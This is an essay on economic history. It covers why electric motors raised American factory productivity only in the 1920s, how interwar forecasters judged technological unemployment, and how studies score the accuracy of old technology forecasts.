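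Few owners would scrap a working factory to get the benefits of unit drive. Suppose an old mill with shafts makes cloth for 10 cents a yard in wages, materials and fuel, and a new electric mill could do it for 8 cents. The new mill must also earn 3 cents a yard to pay for its buildings and machines, so its cloth costs 11 cents. The owner of the old mill can't recover what he spent on it, so he keeps it running at 10 cents. A firm that needs a new mill anyway would have to earn the extra 3 cents with either kind. Its cloth would cost 13 cents a yard with shafts and 11 with electric drive, so it builds the electric mill.

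In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) attribute slow electrification before the 1920s mainly to the fact that replacing factories that were still usable was unprofitable. Owners of old factories often just added motors to their existing equipment. Larger gains required a different building. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have one storey and a light roof, and materials could move through it in a straight line.

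Factory owners also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, usually with steam engines, but by 1919 they bought the current for 57 per cent of it. Power companies had replaced their own steam engines with large turbines, which produced cheaper current, and connected small local systems into regional networks. David and Wright add that state regulation freed the companies from control by individual towns and made it easier for them to raise capital. The real price of current fell substantially after about 1914.

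Some power companies realised that customers needed advice as well as electricity. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, sent out engineers to help sell the service.

### The surge of the 1920s

John Kendrick's productivity series for American manufacturing, which Devine reproduces, shows how long the gains took to appear. The table lists the series' growth rates alongside Devine's figures for the spread of motors.

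| Decade | Growth of output per hour, % a year | Growth of output per unit of capital, % a year | Motors' share of factory power at the end of the decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889–1899 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 5% |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 25% |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1 | −1.9 | 53% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 78% |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half while growth in output per hour slowed slightly. Output per hour then grew about five times as fast. David and Wright find the same acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

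A jump measured from 1919 could be an accident of the war and the slump that followed, so David and Wright also fitted trends to annual output per hour. They found growth of 1.5 per cent a year for 1899–1914 and 5.1 per cent for 1919–29. Total factor productivity also grew faster than in the previous decade in thirteen of fourteen groups of industries. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s. Economists who believe growth usually comes from unrelated inventions in particular trades would have expected much less uniform gains.

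Changes in how much capital American factories needed are some of the best evidence that electricity raised productivity. For decades they had needed more and more capital for each unit of output. In the 1920s that amount fell in all but two of seventeen industry groups, as one would expect if owners were doing without shafts and heavy buildings and running their machines for more of the day. Capital productivity also rose most in the industries where electric motors spread fastest.

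David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to motors. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws stopped this, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to general prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and workers stayed longer, which suited electrified plants, where one careless person could disrupt the whole flow of work. Investment was also high in the 1920s, so many firms were building new factories when the new design was ready.

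Electricity's effect looks smaller in the national accounts than in the factories. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that it contributed 0.10 points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1899 and 1919. For 1919–29, they estimate 0.14 points from the motors themselves and more efficient electricity production, or 0.37 points, roughly a sixth of the growth in output per hour, if the gains from reorganised factories are included. The larger figure depends on David's comparison of industries, which measured how much more total factor productivity accelerated where motors spread faster. Economists have no agreed way to estimate such spillovers, so the true figure is uncertain.

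Even on the larger estimate, most of the growth came from other causes. Manufacturing was only part of the economy, and total factor productivity rose 14 per cent on farms in the decade, compared with 76 per cent in factories. From 1929 to 1941, when electricity's contribution fell to 0.20 points, economy-wide total factor productivity grew slightly faster than it had in the 1920s.

### Dynamos in 1900

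In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s did much to establish growth accounting, remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied by suggesting that people in 1900 might well have said the same about electric dynamos, which had been in commercial use for about twenty years and had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive.

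David was imagining what observers in 1900 could have said about dynamos and productivity, so his remark isn't evidence of what anyone did say. Nobody in 1900 could have checked productivity growth, because growth accounting came into general use only in the 1950s and Kendrick's series appeared in 1961. Dynamos were also not yet everywhere, at least in factories, where electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power, so a well-informed observer would have had no reason to be puzzled that productivity had not risen.

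Engineers wrote vaguely about timing. In 1895 Crocker's paper to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers described a motor on every tool as "the extreme view". In 1904 Dunn wrote only "soon". Duncan's warning about machine tools came closest to a forecast of delay. In the passages that Devine quotes, no engineer gives a year or predicts a jump in national output, and none mentions that owners would wait for their old factories to wear out, the obstacle that David and Wright emphasise.

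Computers took less time than steam to raise productivity growth. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computers, software and telecommunications contributed 0.77 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–95, although the microchip dated only from 1959, and 1.50 points in 1995–2004. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year. The price of computers fell about 22 per cent a year in 1974–95, while the cost of a horsepower of steam fell only about 1.5 per cent a year between 1800 and 1910. Crafts suggested that the real paradox was that people had expected so much of computers.

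### Does a slowdown come before the surge?

Some economists generalized David's account of electricity, arguing that when a general-purpose technology arrives, firms spend years learning to use it and building what it requires, so productivity growth slows before it speeds up. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) compared electricity with information technology in the United States and found that the slowdown was stronger in the computer age. They later wrote that the evidence clearly supported the general pattern.

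Steam does not fit this pattern well. Crafts found that investment in steam engines added 0.04 percentage points a year to the growth of industrial output per worker in 1800–30, 0.11 in 1830–70 and 0.20 in 1870–1910. This rising contribution means that steam was not the reason for any industrial slowdown after 1870, although some writers had blamed slower late Victorian growth in Britain on steam fading before electricity was ready to replace it.

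Whether American productivity growth slowed before 1919 depends on which years are compared. By decade, growth in output per hour declined gently from the 1890s to the 1910s. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, use different years and find growth of 0.85 per cent a year for 1889–1900 and 1.89 per cent for 1900–13, when motors were spreading quickly. They describe American growth before 1913 as a series of long swings, so the choice of starting year can easily produce a slowdown or a recovery.

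They concentrated on the surge, the second half of the theory, because nearly all versions include it. They collected figures on electricity use per factory worker in five countries. For most of the interwar period, American workers used about three times as much as European ones. Britain, France, Germany and Japan reached the American level of 1907 only in the early 1920s, and the level of 1920 in the mid-1930s. If electricity determined when productivity surged, these four countries should have had similar surges later than the American one.

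| Country | Growth of output per worker in manufacturing |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Trend rose between the wars, but less than the figures for the 1920s suggest |
| Britain | Doubled in 1920–38 compared with the years before 1913 |
| Japan | Some acceleration, at an uncertain date |
| Germany | 2.1% a year before 1913 and 2.8% in 1925–38, too small a change to be sure of |
| France | Doubled in the 1920s, then stagnated in the 1930s |

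Britain's productivity improved sooner than its use of electricity would imply. Ristuccia and Solomou also found only a weak correlation (0.22, where 1 is perfect) between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker across 108 British industries from 1930 to 1935.

This last test is weaker than it looks because five years is a short time for owners to rebuild factories, and in these years of slump and recovery output per worker also depended on how busy a factory was. A second test, which looked at the growth left over after allowing for labour and electricity, gave a correlation of 0.57. That is not negligible, though Ristuccia and Solomou call it mild. The comparisons of American factories and cities near dams, which followed industries for longer, found clear gains from electricity.

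The differences between countries are harder to explain away. David and Wright had argued that by the end of the 1930s electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. Ristuccia and Solomou reply that British factories may have used electricity for as many purposes but used far less of it per worker. David and Wright can still defend their own account, because they expected the dynamo's effect to depend on wages, investment and institutions, which differed between countries.

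That defence makes their explanation of the 1920s more convincing but their theory less useful for prediction. To foresee the American productivity surge, a forecaster in 1900 would have needed to know that motors would become cheap and that factories would have to be rebuilt around them, which a few engineers were beginning to understand. They would also have needed to predict a European war, the end of mass immigration and a decade of heavy investment in new plants.

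## Forecasts of shorter hours and lost jobs between the world wars

Earlier forecasters had mostly guessed at what a new technology might do, but by the late 1920s people could see electrified mass production at work. Debate shifted to the workers whom mass production displaced. Some forecasters expected shorter hours for everyone, while others expected some people to be left without jobs.

### Keynes's hundred years

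In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected unemployment in the short run and leisure in the long run. He first gave it as a talk in 1928, to small societies at Winchester College and Cambridge, and published it in October 1930, during the slump.

Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought that European technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1 per cent a year, and that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century.

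Keynes based his forecast of working hours on his view of what people want. He divided needs into those we feel whatever our neighbours have, and those we feel only because we want to be above our neighbours. He thought the second kind might have no limit, but that people could satisfy the first kind quite soon and would then prefer to spend their energy on other things. Most would still want a little work, so they would share out what remained. "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", he wrote, might put off the problem of idleness for a great while. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

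For the present, Keynes warned of "a new disease", technological unemployment, caused by labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". His warning was about the total number of jobs. He called this a temporary phase but gave no date for its end. He also blamed the slump on a banking system that kept interest rates too high.

### Income and hours since 1930

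Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared these predictions with British data up to 2011. Real income per person that year was 5.15 times its 1931 level, having grown about 2.1 per cent a year, the top of Keynes's range. British growth has been much slower since, so the figure for 2030 will probably be nearer six than eight. Most other advanced economies grew faster than Britain over the same period. Keynes's income forecast came true even though neither of his conditions held, since there was a world war and the world's population roughly quadrupled.

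Men's working hours fell by only about a quarter. The last column of the table shows what a fifteen-hour week would have meant, based on Crafts's guesses about what Keynes would have assumed for the rest of a man's life.

| British men | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of paid work a year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
| Waking hours a week outside paid work, before retirement | 63.9 | 76.6 | 97.0 |
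| Expected lifetime hours outside paid work, at age 20 | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |
| Leisure only, without housework and other unpaid work | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Share of waking life in paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

Keynes's forecast of the working week was badly wrong, but over a lifetime men gained slightly more time outside paid work than Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. This was because of longer retirement. A man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mostly because people lived longer. Experts in the 1930s did not expect death rates among the old to fall, so Crafts estimates what Keynes would have predicted by using the 1961 life table and assuming that everyone stops work at 65.

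The lifetime comparison makes Keynes's forecast look more accurate than it was, because longer lives add free hours even if nobody works less. The expected number of years in work hardly changed, at 42.4 in 1931 and 43.0 in 2011. The share of waking life that men spend in paid work is a fairer test, and it fell about three-fifths as far as his forecast implied. Men also took on more housework as their wives took jobs, so leisure alone rose 42 per cent, compared with the 57 per cent the forecast implied.

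Keynes and Crafts both wrote about men. In 1931 only about 10 per cent of married women had paid work. If a husband worked 1,840 hours in 2011 and his wife worked 700, their total was 2,540 hours, more than the 2,500 that a husband worked alone in 1931. For many households, then, the working year has not become shorter.

Economists usually attribute the error to Keynes misjudging how people respond to higher wages. A higher wage makes leisure easier to afford, but it also means that workers give up more pay for each hour they take off. New goods and rivalry with neighbours also kept people wanting more income. Crafts adds that people had to save for longer retirements. He calculates that a man in a typical final-salary pension scheme who went half-time at 55 would lose about 8.8 years' full pay in earnings and pension with the life expectancy of 1931, and about 11 years' with that of 2011.

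Keynes predicted that "in our own lifetimes" people might do all the work of farming, mining and manufacture with a quarter of the usual effort. He cited American factories, whose output per head had risen 40 per cent in the six years to 1925. At that pace, output per head would quadruple in about 25 years. At the pace of the three decades before 1919, it would have taken a century or more. Keynes had extrapolated from exceptionally fast growth, which American factories did not sustain after 1929. He was right that these industries would one day need far fewer people, but most of the workers they no longer needed moved into offices, shops and services instead of working shorter weeks.

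### Prosperity and the American unions

American officials were optimistic about jobs until the crash. In 1929 *Time* summed up a report from an unemployment committee that Herbert Hoover had chaired as "1929 and All's Well", with exceptions for coal, cotton, grain and New England. The trade unions were less sure, and the American Federation of Labor had been hearing reports of lost jobs since 1927. Industrial production reached a record in June 1929, but the Federation counted 9 per cent of trade-union workers as unemployed in the same period, according to *Unemployment in the United States*.

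A household survey in Philadelphia supports the unions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1937) reports that 10.4 per cent of people who wanted work had none in 1929, 46.0 per cent in 1933 and 24.4 per cent in the spring of 1937. One city does not represent the whole country, but the 1929 figure makes it hard to argue that everyone who wanted a job that year had one.

After the crash, many people blamed the Depression entirely on machines. The Technocrats, a group of engineers and their followers, promised every family $20,000 a year for a sixteen-hour week if experts ran the economy. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey made a more careful case in 1934. He calculated that higher productivity had displaced 2,832,000 factory workers between 1919 and 1929 and that growing output had brought 2,416,000 of them back, leaving 416,000 factory jobs permanently lost, with further losses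 on the railways and in coal. Corey argued that productivity was rising faster than production for the first time in American history.

His calculations for factories agree with the figures economic historians use now, but he counted only what he called directly productive workers, which left out the trades that were growing. *Technology and Livelihood* (Fledderus and van Kleeck, 1944) used the census to compare all occupations. Between 1900 and 1930, the number of farm workers per 1,000 Americans fell by 59. The number rose by 20 in manufacturing and building, 5 in transport, 10 in trade, 24 in clerical work, and 17 in public, professional and domestic services. Machines had not reduced the overall share of people with an occupation, which rose slightly, from 383 to 398 per 1,000. However, the census recorded people by their usual occupation, whether or not they had work that week, so these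 figures don't measure unemployment.

### Weintraub's calculation

In 1937 a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, the American government's first large attempt to forecast the social effects of inventions. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported that President Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise. Most of it concerned particular inventions. The chapter on jobs, *Unemployment and increasing productivity* (Weintraub and Posner, 1937), came from a research project on machines and employment that David Weintraub directed at the Works Progress Administration, the agency that gave public work to the unemployed.

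Weintraub's project did not try to count the people who had lost their jobs to machines. His deputy, Irving Kaplan, explained why in the Works Progress Administration's *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937). He gave the example of a coal mine that buys a loading machine and dismisses some of the men who loaded by hand. If the mine would otherwise have closed, the machine saved the jobs of those who stayed, but may have eliminated jobs at a rival mine. Kaplan then imagined nine displaced men. Two stay at the same plant, one of them by replacing another worker, who is laid off. Two find jobs with other firms, one opens a grocery, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill, one goes on holiday and one looks for work. Only the last is clearly unemployed because of the machine, and even he will soon be hard to distinguish from other unemployed people.

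Kaplan proposed a test for the whole economy instead. Labour-saving machines cut total employment only if they save more labour than growing output requires, and unemployment rises if the growth in output does not also provide jobs for newcomers to the workforce. To bring unemployment back to its 1929 rate, output has to reach:

output needed ÷ output in 1929 = (workforce now ÷ workforce in 1929) × (output per worker now ÷ output per worker in 1929)

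If the workforce has grown 10 per cent since 1929 and output per worker 9 per cent, output must be 1.10 × 1.09 = 1.20 times its 1929 level to employ the same share of the workforce. Returning to 1929 output would leave about a sixth of the workforce without jobs, on top of those already unemployed in 1929.

The survey's published figure was also 20 per cent. Output in 1937 would have to be at least that far above its 1929 level to keep unemployment from exceeding that of 1929. The calculation assumed that output per worker would stay at its level in 1935, the latest year with data, and that the mix of goods and services would not change. Further gains in efficiency would raise the target, while a shift towards services, which needed more labour for each dollar of output, would lower it. Part of the 20 per cent was needed to employ a growing workforce, whether or not machines improved.

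Weintraub's figure was a condition for the jobs to appear, not a prediction that they would not. Readers who already feared machines could easily mistake it for such a prediction, because output in 1937 was only just above its 1929 level and an increase of a fifth seemed distant.

### What happened by the 1940s

By present official estimates, output in 1937 was about 5 per cent above that of 1929, and unemployment was still very high, as the calculation implied. Another recession followed. In 1940 output did reach about a fifth above its 1929 level, but unemployment was 14.6 per cent on the standard series, still higher than in 1929.

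Part of this figure depends on how unemployment is defined. Michael Darby's *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* points out that the standard series counts people on federal relief jobs as unemployed, including those who worked for Weintraub's agency. Counting relief workers as employed lowers the rate by 4 to 7 percentage points for 1934 to 1941. Even so, unemployment in 1940 was close to 10 per cent, several times the usual estimate for 1929.

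The formula explains the rest of the gap. The workforce and output per worker had both kept growing since 1937, so by 1940 a 20 per cent rise was no longer enough. The gains in efficiency were large. Time reported that grinding machines bought by motor manufacturers in 1937 finished 850 connecting rods an hour, compared with 250 on the old ones. Another machine let one man bend 120 window strips an hour, where a team of five had bent 50. The magazine correctly concluded that a country could have more production and more unemployment at the same time, which is also Weintraub's point.

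War demand closed the gap. Output in 1941 was about 40 per cent above its 1929 level, and by 1942 unemployment was below 5 per cent. Gordon and Krenn (2010), in *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, attribute 89.1 per cent of the recovery between early 1939 and the end of 1941 to fiscal policy (changes in government spending and taxes) and 34.1 per cent to monetary policy. Other factors together subtracted 23.2 per cent. The extra spending was largely for defence, and most of it came before the United States entered the war. Factories were more mechanised in 1942 than in 1932, so if machines had been the main obstacle to employment, more orders could not have emptied the relief rolls so quickly.

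So the calculation was sound, but the pessimism people drew from it also assumed that demand would never grow enough. In 1939 the National Resources Committee estimated that full employment would have given the country $200 billion more income between 1930 and 1937. Time magazine thought the estimate came at an unlucky moment, since a war boom was about to make people forget the problem. During the war, Fledderus and van Kleeck described widespread anxiety that unemployment would return with peace.

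Mass unemployment did not return to the United States after the war. In 1948, with military spending at a small fraction of its wartime level, unemployment was 3.8 per cent and output was nearly double that of 1929. About 58 million civilians had jobs, some 10 million more than in 1929. This is strong evidence that machines had not permanently reduced the number of jobs. It is weaker evidence that private demand would have recovered without the war, because families had saved a great deal while there was little to buy, and European competitors were in ruins. Keynes's "temporary phase" did end in both Britain and the United States, but he had not foreseen that it would take rearmament to end it.

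### Telephone operators

Weintraub also thought that nearly all the growth in employment between 1920 and 1929 had come from services, and that those jobs differed too much from the disappearing ones for all the displaced workers to have got them. The recovery did not resolve this worry, and nobody could test it properly at the time. Economists can now follow named individuals from one census to the next, and telephone operators are one of the best cases for such a test.

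Connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, in more than half of the national network. Because the company converted different cities in different years, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare young women's jobs in a city before and after its conversion with those in cities that had not yet converted. This let them separate the effect of dialling from that of the Depression, which they could not have done from national figures alone.

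When a city switched to dial telephones, most of its operators' jobs disappeared. But young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants and other services, so some had better jobs than operating a switchboard and some had worse.

The women who already worked as operators did less well. A decade after conversion, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through family trees compiled by genealogists, because most women changed their surname when they married. Schneider and Vipond cite this study and Vipond's own study of nineteenth-century British bootmaking as two of the few direct measurements of technological unemployment. In bootmaking, machines destroyed about 150,000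 jobs and created about 142,000, and the existing bootmakers did not move into the new ones.

The women who followed the operators escaped harm partly because they were young, lived in towns where office work was growing, and had not yet spent years learning a trade. Steelworkers had fewer advantages. The continuous strip mill, which American firms introduced in 1926, could run with as few as 2,000 men and put teams of skilled hand-rollers out of work. Their sons might do well in another industry, but a roller of 50 had little prospect of learning a new trade that paid as much.

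Age mattered just as much where machines were not the main cause of unemployment. In March 1937 the British government analysed the records of about 149,000 men in its depressed areas who had been out of work for at least three months. Almost a third were coal miners, and half of those miners were 45 or older. Lost export markets had done more than machinery to put them out of work, which supports Kaplan's view that one cannot sort the unemployed by cause. The men who most needed the new jobs of the late 1930s were therefore often in the wrong region and too old to take them.

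## Studies that score many old forecasts at once

Keynes was right about income and wrong about working hours, so quoting only one of those forecasts can make him look wise or foolish. The predictions people remember are a biased sample for much the same reason. Several researchers have tried to avoid this bias by collecting old forecasts in bulk and counting how many came true. Published success rates for individual forecasters range from 3 to 100 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how the judges counted.

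### American forecasts of technology and its effects

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. Including those still on the way was generous, because even the latest predictions were about thirty-five years old by then.

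The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* breaks down Wise's results by area in its section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Wise sorted a large number of forecasts that he could judge right or wrong into 18 areas. He found 18 per cent of 22 housing forecasts right, and 78 per cent of 18 forecasts about new materials. The median area scored 45 per cent, and half of the areas scored between 38 and 51 per cent. With so few forecasts in each area, some of the gap between housing and materials is probably luck.

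The textbook calls these rates much better than chance, but nobody knows what rate chance would give. A rate of 45 per cent is poor if most of the forecasts predicted likely outcomes, but impressive if most predicted unlikely ones.

Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. The history of electric power fits this pattern. Engineers who expected a motor on every machine were right, though they expected it too soon, while reformers who expected motors to empty the cities were mostly wrong.

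One reason is that a forecast of an effect usually needs two things to happen. Suppose half of all predicted inventions arrive, and 60 per cent of those that arrive have the predicted effect:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Only 30 per cent of the forecasts of effects came true if we leave out effects that came about in a different way than forecast, as when cars and lorries helped to move American factories out to the suburbs.

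The sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan had already reviewed earlier predictions of inventions for the 1937 government report that included Weintraub's chapter on jobs. He was fairly hopeful about forecasting, provided that forecasters predicted which problem inventors would solve rather than which device would solve it. For example, several methods of landing aircraft in fog were then competing, so it was safer to predict that one would work than to say which.

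In 1893 a critic named Octavus Cohen predicted a "telephote" that would let well-to-do people see and hear their city's entertainments at home. A judge who scores forecasts by purpose will count this as a forecast of television, but one who scores them by device may not.

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined how people before the Second World War had expected the telephone to affect society, and which forecasts had been good and why. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing wires that would run from homes and shops to a central office, which could connect any two of them. The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the people who built the system or from experts on policing.

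This seems to contradict Wise on expertise, but Bell had an advantage besides knowledge, because he was describing what he wanted the company to build and could help carry out his own forecast. According to a post on ibiblio, mobile phones have set the telephone changing again, so some of Pool's verdicts may need revising.

### H. G. Wells and a single judge

Wells published *Anticipations*, his forecast of the twentieth century, in 1901. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a 2007 review by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, who judged about 80 per cent of the book's predictions at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Crabtree was the only judge and tabulated the predictions himself. He admitted that he sometimes had to use his judgement about whether a prediction deserved its own entry, because Wells had written a narrative.

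The blog post *Las más importantes predicciones de H. G. Wells* (2009) reproduces Crabtree's verdicts, which are often kind. Wells thought London might have 20 million people by 2000. Crabtree put the real figure at a little over 8 million but considered Wells's estimate not bad for a hundred-year forecast. He did mark Wells down for expecting the end of democracy and for failing to foresee how the aeroplane would change travel.

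Crabtree also scored Wells as correct for forecasting that society would divide into four classes, one of them a poor underclass that technology had made unemployable. This is one of the few forecasts about jobs in any of these collections. A poor underclass does exist, but the return of American jobs in the 1940s is evidence against Wells's claim that technology caused it.

A hit rate also leaves out whatever the forecaster failed to foresee. Crabtree criticised Wells for not imagining that nearly as many women as men would have jobs, but there was no prediction to mark wrong. American Heritage's *Predicting the Present* describes what 74 prominent Americans told a newspaper syndicate about the 1990s, shortly before the Chicago world's fair of 1893. The president's secretary predicted that the White House would soon need enlarging. A contributor who predicted only that would have scored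 100 per cent, even though none of the 74 mentioned the petrol car.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, listing 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived by 2000.

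Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities separately rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 a forecast that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent met that standard.

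Under this rule, a forecast fails even if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, because the average is 17 ÷ 8 = 2.125. The judges agreed most about clear forecasts, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The satellite forecast was among the best rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated near the bottom.

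About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, and in no other field was the share much above half. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but did not find the reason in its data.

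Albright's explanation is plausible, but it would have helped few people in the steam era make better forecasts. The cost of steam power near Manchester hardly changed between 1800 and 1830, so nobody could have predicted its later fall by extrapolating the trend.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that for each of the 100 innovations on their list, some responsible expert would call its arrival before 2000 very likely, and they thought they would agree about all but 5 to 10. This might just mean that they gave most of the innovations a good chance, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of them to arrive. They called a second list of 25 less likely innovations "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the first list more than 83 per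 cent likely.

Kahn and Wiener wrote elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts on the same 100 innovations in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener's contemporaries would have done better or worse than 45 per cent.

### The same ten forecasts under two rules

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a much more mechanical rule than Albright's panel. A forecast counted as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could therefore be up to three years early or late. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

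Suppose that in 1900 an engineer makes ten forecasts about an imaginary mill town in 1920. A generous judge counts a forecast as correct if at least part of it has come true by 1960. A strict judge counts it only if all of it came true within six years of 1920, between 1914 and 1926.

| Forecast for 1920 | What happens | Generous judge | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main streets have electric light | They do from 1914 | Right | Right |
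| An electric tram runs to the station | It opens in 1916 | Right | Right |
| Most shops have a telephone | They do by 1919 | Right | Right |
| The biggest mill changes from steam to electricity | It does in 1923 | Right | Right |
| Every house has electric light | Half do in 1920, all by 1948 | Right | Wrong |
| All five mills run on electricity | Two do; the others close | Right | Wrong |
| A dam upriver supplies the town's power | It does from 1935 | Right | Wrong |
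| Most homes have an electric cooker | They do by 1955 | Right | Wrong |
| Mill hands work a six-hour day | They never do | Wrong | Wrong |
| Young people stop leaving for the city | They never stop | Wrong | Wrong |

The engineer's forecasts score 80 per cent with one judge and 40 per cent with the other. The more generous judge would have given them 60 per cent in 1930, before the dam and the cookers. The last two forecasts, about what electricity would do for people's lives, fail under either judge's rule.

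The strict rule would also penalize some real forecasts. For example, the railway traffic takers forecast revenue that the companies reached about eight years late. Their forecast was right if dates are ignored, but not for investors who needed dividends in 1850.

### Generous judges and hard ones

Judges can disagree even when a forecast contains a number. In December 1900 John Elfreth Watkins predicted in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that Americans would grow one to two inches taller within a century. In a 2012 interview on KACU, the history editor of the *Saturday Evening Post*, a sister magazine of the *Journal* in 1900, said the prediction was almost exactly right. Mental Floss called it an underestimate because the average man worldwide had grown four inches, although Watkins had written only about Americans.

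He also expected the American population to reach 350 to 500 million. Scientific American called this "not a bad estimate" when the actual population was about 304 million. Mullins's rule for ranges applies to dates, but if it were also applied to amounts, this forecast would count as wrong.

The widest disagreement is over Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technical progress. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, an admirer, wrote that 115 of 147 Kurzweil predictions had come true and that another 12 were essentially correct, off by a year or two:

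(115 + 12) ÷ 147 = 86 per cent

Without the twelve near misses, the rate is 78 per cent. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the predictions that Diamandis had cited and found 7 per cent of them accurate. The near misses can't explain a gap that wide, so the two men must have interpreted the predictions very differently.

Forecasters who grade themselves are not always lenient. The futurist Andy Hines reported on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues had been about 67 per cent accurate. He had written in *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) that when futurists are asked about their record, they often change the subject first, because they see their job as provoking thought. But *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a follow-up to a 1969 study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers in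 between. The follow-up asked the contributors to review their own forecasts, which had been too optimistic. Many of them had lost faith in the whole project.

Luu tried to remove another source of bias by taking futurists from a Wikipedia list instead of choosing them. All of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and several others had written too vaguely to score. Luu then added people remembered for having been right. Steve Yegge, a programmer with long experience at large technology companies, scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent by betting against other people's unlikely predictions.

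Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject makes forecasters more accurate. This may be true, but the second group doesn't prove it, because Luu chose its members for their success. Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered is better evidence, because he counted forecasts from both experts and non-experts.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose three science-fiction writers because they were famous for something other than accurate forecasts, and had researchers score the predictions in their non-fiction. He reported on his blog, Cold Takes, that Isaac Asimov got about half right, Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, and Robert Heinlein was closer to 35 per cent.

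The researchers published their verdicts and paid readers for corrections. One reader objected to the verdict on Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The researchers had marked it correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. The reader thought it was clearly wrong, and the researchers agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous.

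### What happens to economic forecasts

Most of these collections contain almost nothing about wages or productivity. Wise's 18 areas were kinds of technology. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists Albright's nine fields, which range from defence to lifestyle and do not include the economy. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts of weapons and other equipment.

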